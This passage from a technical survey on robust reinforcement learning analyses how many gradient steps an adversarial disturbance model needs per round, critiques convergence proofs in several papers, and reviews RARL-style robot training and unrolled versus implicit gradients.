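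| What the attacker chooses | Does subgradient dominance hold? | Status of convergence to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel from an (s,a)- or r-rectangular set | Yes | Proved, in on the order of ε⁻⁴ defender steps |
| Costs only, with a known kernel | Yes | Proved, at the same rate |
| Kernel from any set with a single worst kernel for every policy | Yes | Proved, at the same rate |
| Kernel from an s-rectangular set | Open | Unproved in general |
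| Kernel from an arbitrary finite set | No | False in general |
| Kernel from a finite (s,a)-rectangular set, and costs from a finite set that links states | Not with a polynomial constant, unless P = NP | No polynomial bound, unless P = NP |

The s-rectangular row matters most for the methods above, because DRPG and SRPG were designed for that case. Their claims of global optimality now lack a proof for s-rectangular sets, although they may well be true. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that dominance holds for these sets, and DRPG approached the value-iteration optimum on such sets in experiments, which is consistent with the conjecture. Dynamic programming solves these problems whether or not the conjecture is true. The general theorem that Kumar and colleagues cite for their L_p sets is false, but a counterexample with two isolated kernels does not settle whether the theorem's conclusion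 holds when the set is a ball. Their method for evaluating a policy does not depend on the theorem.

One way to guarantee a single worst kernel is a quadratic penalty like that of Nouiehed and colleagues, here (τ/2)‖φ − φ₀‖² with φ₀ the estimated kernel. It works if the set is convex and τ is large enough, but the required τ can be very large. The general smoothness bound of Wang and colleagues for the attacker's problem is 2γS²/(1−γ)³, or 7,200 for two states and γ = 0.9. At τ = 7,200, moving the kernel a distance of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 36, more than three times the greatest total cost the attacker could inflict. A smaller τ may be enough in a particular problem, but the designer would have to establish that from the curvature of J in φ.

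## Continuous-time robust control: how many attacker steps per round

The tolerance schedules in the previous section set how accurate the attacker must be in each round, but not how many gradient steps that takes. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) derive a step count for continuous-time systems in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The count grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. An attacker that starts from its last attack can sometimes use the same small number of steps in every round.

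The state x follows a differential equation,

dx/dt = f(t, x, u), with f = f̄(t, x, u) + g_φ(t, x, u),

where f̄ is the designer's model and g_φ is an error term, here a neural network. The attacker chooses the network's weights φ from a compact set. The defender's policy sets the control u = π_θ(t, x). The cost J(θ, φ) adds up a running cost r from time 0 to time T, plus a final cost R that depends on where the state ends.

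### Two ways to compute the attacker's gradient

The *pathwise* method works forwards in time. Alongside the state it tracks y, the derivative of the state with respect to φ, which starts at zero and follows

dy/dt = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) y + ∂f/∂φ.

The chain rule then gives the derivative of the cost from y. This takes a lot of computation for a large attack network because y has a column for every weight.

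The *adjoint* method works backwards. It tracks p, the amount that a small displacement of the state would add to the remaining cost. This vector has only one entry per state coordinate. It starts from the slope of R at time T and follows

−dp/dt = ∂r/∂x + (∂f/∂x)ᵀ p.

The attacker's gradient is the integral of pᵀ ∂f/∂φ over time.

This equation for p is incomplete for a policy that reacts to the state, because its derivation holds the actions fixed while φ changes. A different φ leads to different states and so to different actions. For example, suppose x starts at zero and follows dx/dt = u + φ with u = −x, and the cost is x² over one unit of time. The printed formula then overstates the attacker's gradient by 40%. Adding the policy's reaction to the equation for p would remove this error, but taking more attacker steps would not. Simulating the system in time steps of length h adds a gradient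 error of order h, which also does not depend on N.

### A PL condition for projected steps

The attacker projects φ back onto the allowed set after each step. As the first section explained, the ordinary PL condition loses its meaning at a boundary. Veeravalli and colleagues therefore replace the gradient with the *projected gradient*,

G(φ) = [proj(φ + η∇_φJ) − φ] / η,

which is the distance actually moved divided by the step size η. It equals ∇_φJ when the step stays inside the set, and it is zero at a worst attack on the boundary of a convex set. Their modified PL condition is

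½‖G(φ)‖² ≥ μ (V(θ) − J(θ, φ)).

For a convex set and η ≤ 1/L22, each projected step raises J by at least (η/2)‖G‖². The argument from the first section then gives, with ρ = 1 − ημ,

gap after N steps ≤ ρᴺ · starting gap.

This is their theorem on the attacker's linear convergence, and it assumes exact gradients.

They derive the modified condition for an attacker who sets a table of d transition probabilities directly. The derivation assumes that the process visits every non-terminal state at least D times on average, that the remaining cost in each such state is at least C, and that changing the kernel changes the visits to any state by at most a factor of M. It also assumes ‖G‖ ≥ β‖∇_φJ‖ for some β > 0. These assumptions give μ = β²DC/(2Md). With D = C = β = 1, M = 2 and d = 1,000, μ is 1/4,000, and even with η = 1 the attacker would need about 9,200 steps to cut the bound tenfold.

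The assumption about β fails at the worst kernel, which the attacker is trying to reach. The gradient ∇_φJ is never zero, because each entry is a product of expected visits, an action probability and a remaining cost. But G is zero at the worst kernel in a convex set, so no positive β works there. Veeravalli and colleagues suggest a softer projection that stops just inside the boundary, but it would also stop the attacker short of the worst attack.

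The modified condition can fail even without this assumption. Let J = φ with φ between 0 and 1. Near the maximum the value gap is 1 − φ and G is (1 − φ)/η, so the left side of the condition shrinks as the square of the gap and eventually falls below the right side for any μ. The same happens whenever a worst attack is on the boundary and J decreases from it with nonzero slope in some allowed direction. In this example the failure is harmless, because the next projected step lands exactly on the maximum. Karimi and colleagues give a version of PL for constrained problems that measures how much a projected step can gain instead of how far it moves. That version holds in this example and gives a linear rate, so it is probably the better assumption.

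Another way to avoid the boundary is to leave the weights unbounded and pass the network's output through a squashing function such as tanh. The ordinary PL condition might then apply, but the worst attack may be approached only as the weights go to infinity, as in the two-action example in the section on federated learning.

### The double loop and its step count

The algorithm is a double loop like DRPG, with one defender step per round and a tolerance ε_k for the attacker's value gap. The convergence theorem assumes that J satisfies PL in θ for every fixed attack, with a constant ν. It also limits how far the transition kernel may move between rounds. Let M_k be the largest factor by which the attacker's update in round k raises the expected visits to any state, and let M̄ bound the geometric mean of these factors. For a geometric rate, the theorem needs

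c = M̄(1 − ην) < 1,

where η is now the defender's step size. If ην = 0.1, the factors must average less than about 1.11. When the tolerance shrinks by at least the factor c each round, the theorem says that after K rounds V(θ) exceeds its minimum by at most cᴷ times a constant.

To reach accuracy ε, it is enough to have

K of order ln(1/ε)/ln(1/c) rounds, with N = ln(J_max/ε)/ln(1/ρ) attacker steps in each,

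where J_max is the largest possible cost. The total number of gradient evaluations is K(1 + N), which grows as ln²(1/ε). For example, with c = 0.9, ρ = 0.8 and all costs at most 1, an accuracy of 0.001 takes 66 rounds of 31 attacker steps, or 2,112 gradients including the defender's. An accuracy of one in a million takes 132 rounds of 62 steps, or 8,316 gradients.

The proof of the convergence theorem contains an error. Because costs are nonnegative, moving the kernel multiplies any policy's cost by at most M_k. The proof applies the same factor to the policy's excess cost over the best policy for the current kernel. But a policy that was optimal before the move had zero excess cost, and it may have a positive excess afterwards.

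A variant of the driver from the previous section shows that the theorem is false as stated, at least in the discrete setting that its proof uses. A trip costs 2 with a delay and 1 without one. The attacker chooses which road has a 51% chance of delay, and the other road has a 49% chance. If the driver takes road A with probability p, the expected cost is 1.49 + 0.02p when A is the worse road and 1.51 − 0.02p when B is, so the worst-case cost is V = 1.5 + 0.02|p − ½|. Against either attack, PL holds with ν = 0.01. Switching roads changes the visits to any state by a factor of at most 0.51/0.49 ≈ 1.04. The cost is linear in p, so a step size of 10 is allowed, and c is about 0.94. Starting from p = 0.6, the driver moves to 0.4, the attacker switches roads, the driver moves back to 0.6, and the cycle repeats. V stays 0.002 above its minimum forever, while the theorem's bound falls to about 0.000003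 after 200 rounds. The attacker is exact in every round, so the failure comes from the kink in V at p = ½.

The linear rate does hold when V is smooth, for example when the attacker is unconstrained and satisfies PL. In that case it needs no limit on the kernel's movement. With φ* the worst attack at θ,

½‖∇V(θ)‖² = ½‖∇_θJ(θ, φ*)‖²

≥ ν (J(θ, φ*) − min over y of J(y, φ*))

≥ ν (V(θ) − min V).

The last line holds because J(y, φ*) never exceeds V(y). V therefore inherits the PL condition from J. Combined with the first section's bound on a defender step of size 1/L, this gives

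excess after the step ≤ (1 − ν/L) · excess before it + e²/(2L),

where the excess is V(θ) − min V and e is the gradient error. Since e² is at most 2·L12²/μ times the value gap, geometrically shrinking tolerances give geometric convergence, and the ln²(1/ε) count stands. The defender's PL condition remains an assumption. Veeravalli and colleagues derive it for general policies from a requirement that the gradient's largest entry be at least the average remaining cost, but this excludes any optimal policy with zero gradient.

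### Warm starts and drift

The factor N = ln(J_max/ε)/ln(1/ρ) treats every round as if the attacker knew nothing. If the defender has moved only a little, the last attack is still nearly the worst. Let Δ be the value gap at the end of a round and let the defender then move a distance s. By the smoothness of V and J in θ,

new starting gap ≤ Δ + e·s + ½(L + L11)s².

The last two terms are the *drift*, the extra harm left for the attacker to do because the defender moved. The first of these terms is small when the old attack was accurate, since e is the gradient error at that attack. The attacker's next run has to remove only Δ plus the drift.

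Suppose that each round must cut the tolerance by a factor q. The number of steps is then

N ≥ ln((1 + drift/Δ)/q) / ln(1/ρ).

So N stays constant if the drift shrinks in proportion to the tolerance. The table uses ρ = 0.8 and q = 0.9, with three assumptions about the starting gap. In the second column, the drift is always three times the current tolerance. In the third, the drift stays at three times the first tolerance. In the fourth, the attacker restarts every round with a gap 100 times the first tolerance.

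| Round | Warm start, shrinking drift | Warm start, constant drift | Restart in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| 50 | 7 | 29 | 45 |
| 100 | 7 | 53 | 68 |
| Total for 100 rounds | 700 | about 2,900 | about 4,500 |

In the last two columns, N grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required in that round. The drift shrinks fast enough when the defender's squared step shrinks at least as fast as the tolerance. This happens in the smooth case above if the tolerance falls no faster than the defender's excess cost. The total number of gradients then grows as ln(1/ε) instead of ln²(1/ε). At a kink, the defender may keep taking steps of the same length, as the driver does, so the drift does not shrink.

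If the drift is constant and the tolerance need not shrink, a constant N is again enough. The gap settles at no more than

drift · ρᴺ/(1 − ρᴺ),

which for ρ = 0.8 is four times the drift with one attacker step per round, about half of it with five, and about 1% of it with twenty.

The algorithm of Veeravalli and colleagues uses a warm start, but their step count doesn't account for it. Their bound on the attacker depends on the starting gap, which they then replace with J_max.

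Related optimisation papers prove that the saving is possible. *The Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2021) combines warm starts with a changing tolerance to solve each subproblem in a constant number of iterations, whereas methods with a fixed target accuracy usually need more by a factor of log(1/ε). *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (2021) obtains an iteration count of order κ·log κ under PL, also independent of ε, where κ is the ratio of smoothness to μ. However, its inner loop updates both players on an auxiliary problem, so its iterations are not attacker steps alone.

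A warm start can also help when the inner player is a policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that if the first policy is close enough to its target, every later policy stays near its moving target, and the bound on the gradient bias falls exponentially with the number of inner steps. Bossens and Nitanda's earlier discrete-time method, in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), allows either a fixed tolerance or one that shrinks by the discount factor each round.

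### What changes with sampled gradients

Everything so far assumes exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from simulated runs, Veeravalli and colleagues claim that the total number of runs is of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. They use about 1/ε² runs to estimate each gradient accurately enough, and the number of gradients adds only logarithmic factors.

This theorem counts the attacker's steps using the linear rate for steps of constant size, but that rate doesn't apply here. To limit the accumulated noise, the theorem shrinks the attacker's step by a factor γ < 1 after every step of the inner loop, so the total distance the attacker can travel is bounded however many steps it takes. If the first step closes 10% of the gap and γ = 0.9, multiplying the guaranteed reductions over infinitely many steps only lowers the bound on the gap to about 36% of its starting value.

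Taking a constant number of attacker steps per round with larger batches would avoid this problem. The noise floor from the section on federated learning implies that about 1/ε runs per gradient keep the value gap near ε. If V is smooth and both players satisfy PL, the defender's excess also settles near ε, and the total number of runs is of order 1/ε, ignoring logarithms. With small batches, the attacker has to average out the noise over time. *A Cubic Regularization Approach for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2021) bounds the attacker's distance from the maximiser by a term that falls only as 1/√N in the number of steps N, even under strong concavity, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

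Veeravalli and colleagues also study a single-loop method, *mean-field Langevin descent-ascent*, which trains a population of policies against a population of attackers. In each round, every policy takes one step against its average gradient over all the attackers, and every attacker takes one step along its average gradient over all the policies, both with random noise added. The theory sets the policies' step size to a small enough fraction of the attackers' that the attackers can keep up. The theorem covers noisy gradients and shows that the method needs on the order of 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors, but it holds only for infinitely large populations and an objective with a penalty that keeps each population close to a Gaussian distribution. For finite populations, the total number of runs would be of order ε⁻³ if the error fell in inverse proportion to the population size, but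 the interaction between the two populations might amplify the error.

### Experiments on linear-quadratic tasks with neural dynamics

The test problems have a two-dimensional state, a two-dimensional control, linear nominal dynamics and a quadratic cost. The attacker adds a small neural network to the dynamics, with every weight between −1 and 1. Training lasts 100 rounds, each with 4 policy updates and 20 attacker steps. In most methods, the attacker restarts from the nominal model every round, because warm-started attackers in preliminary runs quickly settled on one set of dynamics and the policy then trained only against those. The stochastic adjoint method did not have this problem, so its attacker kept the warm start.

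After training, a new attacker takes 100 pathwise gradient steps against each policy. The table gives the normalised costs, averaged over five runs, where lower is better. A *zero-order* attacker estimates its gradient from cost values alone. The last column gives the highest cost among 50 random perturbations, used in place of the test attacker.

| Policy gradient | Trained without an attacker | Trained with a gradient attacker | Trained with a zero-order attacker | Gradient-attacker policy, worst of 50 random perturbations |
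|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 0.550 | 0.434 | 0.521 | 0.465 |
| Stochastic adjoint | 0.510 | 0.410 | 0.572 | 0.423 |
| Deterministic adjoint | 0.550 | 0.518 | – | 0.477 |
| Discrete-time (REINFORCE) | 1.303 | 0.974 | – | 0.882 |

Training with a gradient attacker lowered the cost for all four methods, but the standard errors are at least 0.1, so most of these differences are uncertain. The gap between the continuous-time and discrete-time methods is larger. Veeravalli and colleagues attribute it to the dynamics between time steps, which the continuous-time gradients account for. The gap could also come from REINFORCE weighting log-probabilities by sampled costs, which usually gives a noisier gradient. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

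The zero-order results suggest that the attacker's quality matters. On an untrained policy, the zero-order attacker reached 82% of the cost that either gradient method reached in the same 100 steps, but policies trained against it did only about as well as policies trained with no attacker. This fits the earlier finding that an attack can achieve most of the worst-case cost and still give the defender a poor gradient, although five runs are too few to establish it. Veeravalli and colleagues did not vary the number of attacker steps, so their results cannot show whether 20 steps were enough.

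The test attacker did not always find the worst case either. For the pathwise and stochastic adjoint policies, 50 random perturbations produced a higher average cost than 100 gradient steps. The benefit of robust training is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the third column. Under random perturbations, the robust pathwise policy did worse than the non-robust one, with an average cost of 0.120 compared with 0.094 and a worst cost of 0.465 compared with 0.353.

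The mean-field method, with 25 policies and 25 attackers, reached a cost of 0.193 with the deterministic adjoint gradient and 0.404 with the discrete-time one. Each figure is for the policy that did best on the test, whereas the double loop trains only one policy. Costs varied widely within a population, so part of the mean-field method's advantage comes from this selection. The method also evaluated 625 policy-attacker pairs in each of 50 rounds, or 31,250 in all, while the double loop made 2,400 gradient updates. A fair comparison would give the double loop the same amount of computation and also select the best of several policies trained with it.

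## Learned disturbance policies in simulated robots

A controller that works in a simulator can fail on a real robot because the simulator's friction, masses or contact forces are slightly wrong. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated such errors as extra forces on the robot and trained a second neural network, the attacker, to choose them. Later work on robots has mostly kept their scheme, called RARL, and changed the number of attackers, the objective or the update schedule.

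### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

The robots are simple figures in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The attacker pushes at fixed points, for example on the walker's feet, and its reward is the negative of the defender's. Both policies see the full state and act at every time step. Training alternates between two blocks:

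1. the defender trains for N_μ iterations while the attacker stays fixed;
2. the attacker trains for N_ν iterations while the defender stays fixed.

Each iteration collects a batch of runs and makes one update with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much a policy can change at once. N_ν is the N in the earlier sections. Pinto and colleagues give no value for N_μ or N_ν and don't compare different values.

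Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trained 50 policies per robot from different random seeds, then trained a new attacker against each finished policy. The RARL policies did better under these attacks than policies trained without an attacker, and also did better when masses and friction changed. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy for the walker earned a reward of 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training, but the two methods were about equal on the hopper and a swimming robot.

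The earlier convergence results do not cover this procedure. Nobody has shown that the attacker's objective satisfies the PL condition, and the smoothness constants are unknown. They may be very large, since a slightly harder push can decide whether a robot falls. The attacker's block ends after a set number of iterations, however large the remaining value gap is. The defender then takes many steps against the same attack, whereas the bounds assume a single step. In linear systems, taking many steps can be enough to cause instability. Pinto and colleagues also assume that the game has the same value whichever player commits first. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this assumption generally fails for neural policies, because the objective is neither convex in one player's parameters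 nor concave in the other's. The alternating training may then have no equilibrium to converge to.

### An attacker that lags behind

The defender always trains against an attack prepared for an older version of itself. More attacker steps reduce this lag, but only up to a point.

The quadratic example from the first section, J = θφ − φ²/2, shows the limit. Its gradient error is the distance between φ and θ, and each attacker step halves that distance. The table gives the average gradient error, in units of one defender step, when the defender moves steadily in one direction and the pattern has settled.

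| Defender steps per block | Attacker steps per block | Average gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.5 |

With ten defender steps per block, the attacker can start each block almost perfectly adapted to the defender and still be nine steps out of date by the end. Only a shorter block or smaller defender steps would reduce the resulting error. Alternating ten attacker steps with ten defender steps gives more than four times the error of alternating single steps, even though the ratio of updates is the same.

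The attacker's lag is easy to measure in a real training run by freezing the defender, continuing to train the attacker, and recording how much the cost rises. This rise is a lower bound on the value gap.

### An attacker in a weak local optimum

Suppose that a push from the right causes the defender a loss of 1 + θ, a push from the left causes a loss of 2 − θ, and pushes in between cause little loss. At θ = 0 the worst attack comes from the left, so the defender should raise θ. An attacker that has learned to push from the right gives a gradient of the opposite sign. The defender therefore lowers θ, which makes the robot more vulnerable to pushes from the left. The attacker never switches to the left because every small change to its policy reduces the loss it causes.

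More attacker steps do not help here. They bring the attacker closer to a suboptimal local maximum, where its gradient goes to zero, so the error bound from the first section would wrongly indicate a nearly perfect attack. Restarting from a different policy can help, which is why Veeravalli and colleagues dropped the warm start in most of their experiments. RARL, however, continues from the last policy.

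Learned attackers are probably often weaker than the optimal one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) notes that deep reinforcement learning usually does not reach the globally optimal policy in large tasks, and this also applies to attackers trained with it. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. They trained attackers whose perturbation of the robot's observations could change only by a limited amount between time steps. Against an existing robust defence, the attackers did less damage when this limit was loosened. Every perturbation sequence that satisfies the tight limit also satisfies the loose one, so an optimal attacker would have done at least as much damage under the loose limit. Loosening the limit therefore seems to have made good attacks harder to find.

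### Policies that cycle

The defender can also learn to resist one attack, then lose that resistance while it learns to resist the next. Let θ be how far a robot leans to the right, and let φ be the force pushing it to the right, which ranges from −1 to 1. The cost is J = θφ. The worst-case value is |θ|, which is smallest when the robot stands upright. The attacker and the defender both use a step size of 0.1, and the defender takes one step per round, starting from θ = 1 and φ = 0.

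With one attacker step per round, the attacker and defender circle indefinitely, and θ keeps swinging between about −1 and 1. The swings shrink to about 0.32 with ten attacker steps and to 0.1, the length of one defender step, with a hundred. With N attacker steps, their size falls only as 1/√N, because the attacker's gradient equals θ and so shrinks as the robot approaches upright.

Long defender blocks undo this benefit. If the attacker always finds the worst push but the defender takes ten steps against it, θ moves by 1 in every block. A robot that starts at θ = 0.5 alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 and never improves. To stop this cycle, the defender has to use shorter blocks, take smaller steps, or train against earlier attacks as well as the current one.

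It is unclear how often trained robots cycle. Testing the current defender against saved copies of earlier attackers would show this, but published experiments mostly report final performance.

### Training against a herd of attackers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses several attackers to reduce the risk of a weak optimum. Its theory starts with a fixed set of untrained attackers. Two attackers are distinct if, for some defender, the values they produce differ by more than ε. If attackers distinct from all those already in the set are added until none remain, then for every defender, the most harmful attacker in the set comes within ε of the worst-case value. The subgradient argument for robust Markov decision processes needs this kind of accuracy.

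Dong and colleagues conclude that about 1/ε attackers are enough, but their theorem only gives a lower bound on the number of attackers, and the true number can be far larger. For example, let θ and φ be vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and let J be their inner product. Covering all attacks to accuracy ε then takes at least (1/ε)ᵈ attackers. With d = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000, whereas the theorem's lower bound is 20. A neural attacker has thousands of parameters, so d would be much larger than 4.

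A second theorem covers attackers drawn at random. If all its constants are 1, 29 attackers give a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 of the worst case for one given defender. But this assumes the chance of drawing an attacker within distance ε of the worst one is at least proportional to ε. When the draws are spread evenly over four dimensions, the chance is proportional to ε⁴, and the same guarantee requires about 30,000 attackers.

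The practical algorithm, ROLAH, therefore trains its ten attackers, which means neither theorem covers it. In each round it runs the defender against all ten, updates the three that do the most harm, tests all ten again, and updates the defender on runs against the three that now do the most harm. Each selected attacker gets one update per defender update.

The table shows the average normalised reward under a new attacker trained against the finished policy, with 10 random seeds. PPO is a widely used alternative to TRPO.

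| Robot | One attacker, TRPO | Herd, TRPO | One attacker, PPO | Herd, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Walker | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The herd did much better in five of the six comparisons, although the results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 0.43. The herd used more simulation per round, and Dong and colleagues do not compare it with a single attacker given the same amount of simulation. Some of the gain may come from the extra attacker training, or from choosing the best of several starting points, which a single attacker with restarts could also do.

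Dong and colleagues also use the average over the worst three attackers to keep the defender from becoming too cautious in response to one unlikely attack. But if all three attackers reached the worst attack, their average would equal the worst-case value and the defender would become too cautious again. Averaging prevents this only while the attackers differ, so training them for longer could remove the benefit.

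### Keeping past attackers

GRAD, a method from Liang and colleagues, keeps every attacker and defender it has trained. It measures how well each defender does against each attacker, then computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to these stored policies, which assigns a probability to each policy. It trains a new defender against attackers drawn from the equilibrium and a new attacker against defenders drawn from it, adds both to the stored policies, and repeats.

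This addresses cycling. In the leaning example, once the set contains pushes in both directions, a defender that leans either way gains nothing on average. However, the result is a random choice among stored defenders. A robot that leans fully left or fully right with equal probability has an expected cost of zero against any fixed push, but each of the two policies has a worst-case cost of 1, so an engineer who deploys only one of them loses the protection.

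Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and actions are discrete. It converges because there are then only finitely many deterministic policies, and each round before convergence must add a new one. To get an equilibrium of accuracy ε, each new policy must come within ε/4 of the best response, so the proof doesn't cover a short inner loop. It also doesn't cover their robots, which have continuous actions. In the worst case, the number of rounds can be exponential.

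GRAD generally did better than earlier defences on five MuJoCo robots. When the attacker altered the humanoid's actions, GRAD earned 17% more reward than the other methods under ordinary attacks and 40% more under attacks that changed slowly. It trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots, which took about 20 hours on one GPU, and 20 million on the other two, which took about 40 hours. The alternating-training baselines used for observation attacks trained for only 2 or 10 million steps, depending on the task, so longer training could explain part of GRAD's advantage, at least in that comparison.

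### Changing the attacker's objective

If the force limit is generous, an attacker that maximises the cost tends to push as hard as it can, and the defender may stop learning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, instead reward the attacker for the ratio

accumulated cost / accumulated squared force.

The attacker gains from pushing harder only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. Both policies learn by DDPG, a method for training deterministic policies, and the algorithm updates both at every time step.

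The ratio can also make the attacker push too weakly. Suppose the cost is A + Bw², where A is the cost without a disturbance and w² is the accumulated squared force. The ratio is then B + A/w², which is largest when the attacker barely pushes. In practice, Lee and Lee add 1 to both normalising terms. For this quadratic cost, pushing harder then always raises the ratio if B > A + 1 and always lowers it if B < A + 1. If a fall adds a sudden penalty, this no longer holds, and the attacker can gain by pushing just hard enough to cause a fall.

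Changing the objective also changes the gradient that the defender would get from an accurate attacker. The defender still follows the gradient of the cost, but the attack now maximises the ratio, so the response term no longer vanishes, as in the first section's example with two different objectives. The update doesn't follow the gradient of the worst-case ratio either, because it ignores the defender's influence on the accumulated force. Running the attacker for more steps would not remove either discrepancy.

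Lee and Lee compared their method with RARL on two balancing tasks, with 20 seeds each. The test force was constant, so the measured costs are not worst-case costs.

| Task | Test force | RARL cost | Ratio method cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 5.13 | 2.63 |
| Double pendulum | 6 | 8.01 | 7.29 |
| Single pendulum | 0 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| Single pendulum | 6 | 28.48 | 34.14 |

The only large and statistically clear advantage in the table is on the double pendulum at force 4. A fall in that task ends the episode and adds a penalty of 10, which fits the analysis above. But the two methods also used different update schedules. RARL alternated between the players in blocks of ten episodes, which is 1,000 time steps on the single pendulum, while the ratio method updated both players continuously. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the objective or the update schedule caused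 the advantage.

A further test raises doubts about the RARL attacker. Lee and Lee trained a defender against random forces instead of a learned attacker. On the double pendulum, this defender had a lower cost than RARL at every test force up to 2, though RARL did better at 4.

### Experiments that vary the update ratio

Few controlled comparisons of the update ratio seem to exist. In the most direct one, Huang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander against an attacker that delays its commands by up to ten time steps. They compared one attacker update per defender update with three, using five random seeds and 48 test episodes for each policy. In their training curves, which they plot without numerical values, both versions were less stable than a third method in which the defender's gradient accounts for the attacker's response.

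This result is weak evidence about how accurate a zero-sum attacker needs to be. The attacker's objective also rewarded it for keeping the task solvable, so the defender's partial gradient omitted the response term at either ratio. Three attacker updates per round also use more compute than one, and Huang and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal compute.

They also used the 1:3 ratio in a zero-sum game where a car has to merge onto a highway. After about 20 iterations, the attacker had learned to block the lane before the car could enter it, and the defender's reward stayed at the lowest possible value for the rest of training. A more accurate attacker would not have helped, because when every policy fails, V hardly varies with θ and its gradient is close to zero. The experiment has no 1:1 run for comparison, so a slower attacker might have had the same result.

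In an ablation, Dong and colleagues varied how many attackers they updated per round. On the hopper, the defender's normalised reward under a newly trained attacker was 0.63 when they updated all ten and 0.84 when they updated only the worst three. The policy trained with ten updates did badly even against the strongest attacker from its own herd. More attacker training in total therefore led to a weaker defender, but this doesn't show what happens when a single attacker takes more steps. Updating all ten may have made the attackers more alike, or changed the defender's opponents too quickly.

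*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which studies attacks on observations, calls the attacker's update frequency "somewhat arbitrary". Updating the attacker at every step worked well, but resetting and retraining it every 1,000 to 2,000 steps made training slightly more stable. This small improvement may not be due to the number of updates, because a reset also removes the attacker's warm start and may let it leave a weak local optimum.

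## Differentiating through the attacker's finite run

Nearly all the methods so far treat the attack φ_N as a constant when computing the defender's gradient. But the attacker trained against θ, so a small change in θ would have changed φ_N slightly. A defender that knows the attacker's update rule can account for this dependence, which often gives a better estimate of ∇V from the same number of attacker steps.

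### Plug-in, unrolled and implicit gradients

The *plug-in* gradient is the estimate from the earlier sections, ∇_θJ(θ, φ_N). The *unrolled* gradient is the full derivative of J(θ, φ_N(θ)),

∇_θJ(θ, φ_N) + D_Nᵀ ∇_φJ(θ, φ_N), with D_N = dφ_N/dθ.

Differentiating the attacker's update φ_{k+1} = φ_k + η∇_φJ(θ, φ_k) gives D_N step by step:

D_{k+1} = (I + η∇²_φφJ) D_k + η∇²_φθJ.

The recursion starts from D_0 = 0 if the attacker's starting point does not depend on θ.

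In the quadratic example, J = θφ − φ²/2, an attacker that starts from φ = 0 reaches φ_N = θ(1 − (1−η)ᴺ) after N steps, which is also the plug-in gradient. Substituting φ_N into J gives θ²(1 − (1−η)^(2N))/2, so the unrolled gradient is θ(1 − (1−η)^(2N)). At θ = 1, the true gradient is 1, the plug-in error is (1−η)ᴺ and the unrolled error is (1−η)^(2N). For η = 0.5 and N = 3, the plug-in gradient is 0.875 and the unrolled gradient is 0.984, which the plug-in gradient reaches after six steps.

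The *implicit* gradient replaces D_N with the formula for the response of a fully trained attacker, −(∇²_φφJ)⁻¹∇²_φθJ, evaluated at φ_N, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker reached φ_N. In the quadratic example this factor is 1, and the estimate φ_N + (θ − φ_N) = θ is exact even before the attacker's first step. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) shows that near a local optimum, under a contraction assumption, unrolling infinitely many steps gives exactly the implicit gradient.

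The controller from the second section is a harder test because its cost is not quadratic in the disturbance. At k = 0.6, the true gradient is −0.206. With the attacker starting at l = 0 and taking steps of size 0.05, the formulas for J give the following estimates.

| Attacker steps N | Plug-in | Unrolled | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.333 | +0.333 | −0.238 |
| 1 | +0.145 | +0.023 | −0.232 |
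| 2 | +0.015 | −0.121 | −0.219 |
| 3 | −0.071 | −0.179 | −0.212 |
| 4 | −0.126 | −0.199 | −0.208 |

The unrolled gradient has the right sign after two steps, and the plug-in gradient has it after three. As in the quadratic example, unrolling has about the same effect as doubling N. The unrolled gradient is −0.121 after two steps, close to the plug-in value of −0.126 after four. The implicit gradient has the right sign before the attacker takes any steps.

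### When the error is squared

Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, analysed all three estimators. Their results carry over to a maximum by changing signs. They assume that the second derivatives of J exist and are Lipschitz, and that each θ has a single best attack, which lies inside the allowed set and varies differentiably with θ. Let d be the distance from φ_N to that attack. The plug-in error is at most L12·d, as before. For the unrolled gradient, a Taylor expansion around the best attack gives

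error ≤ ‖R_N‖·d + C·d²,

where C is a constant and R_N = ∇²_θφJ + D_Nᵀ∇²_φφJ at the best attack. R_N is zero when D_N equals the derivative of the best attack. The unrolled gradient therefore gains an order of accuracy only if D_N converges along with φ_N, which does not follow from the convergence of φ_N alone. The implicit gradient has an error of order d² whenever ∇²_φφJ is invertible and the response formula changes smoothly with φ.

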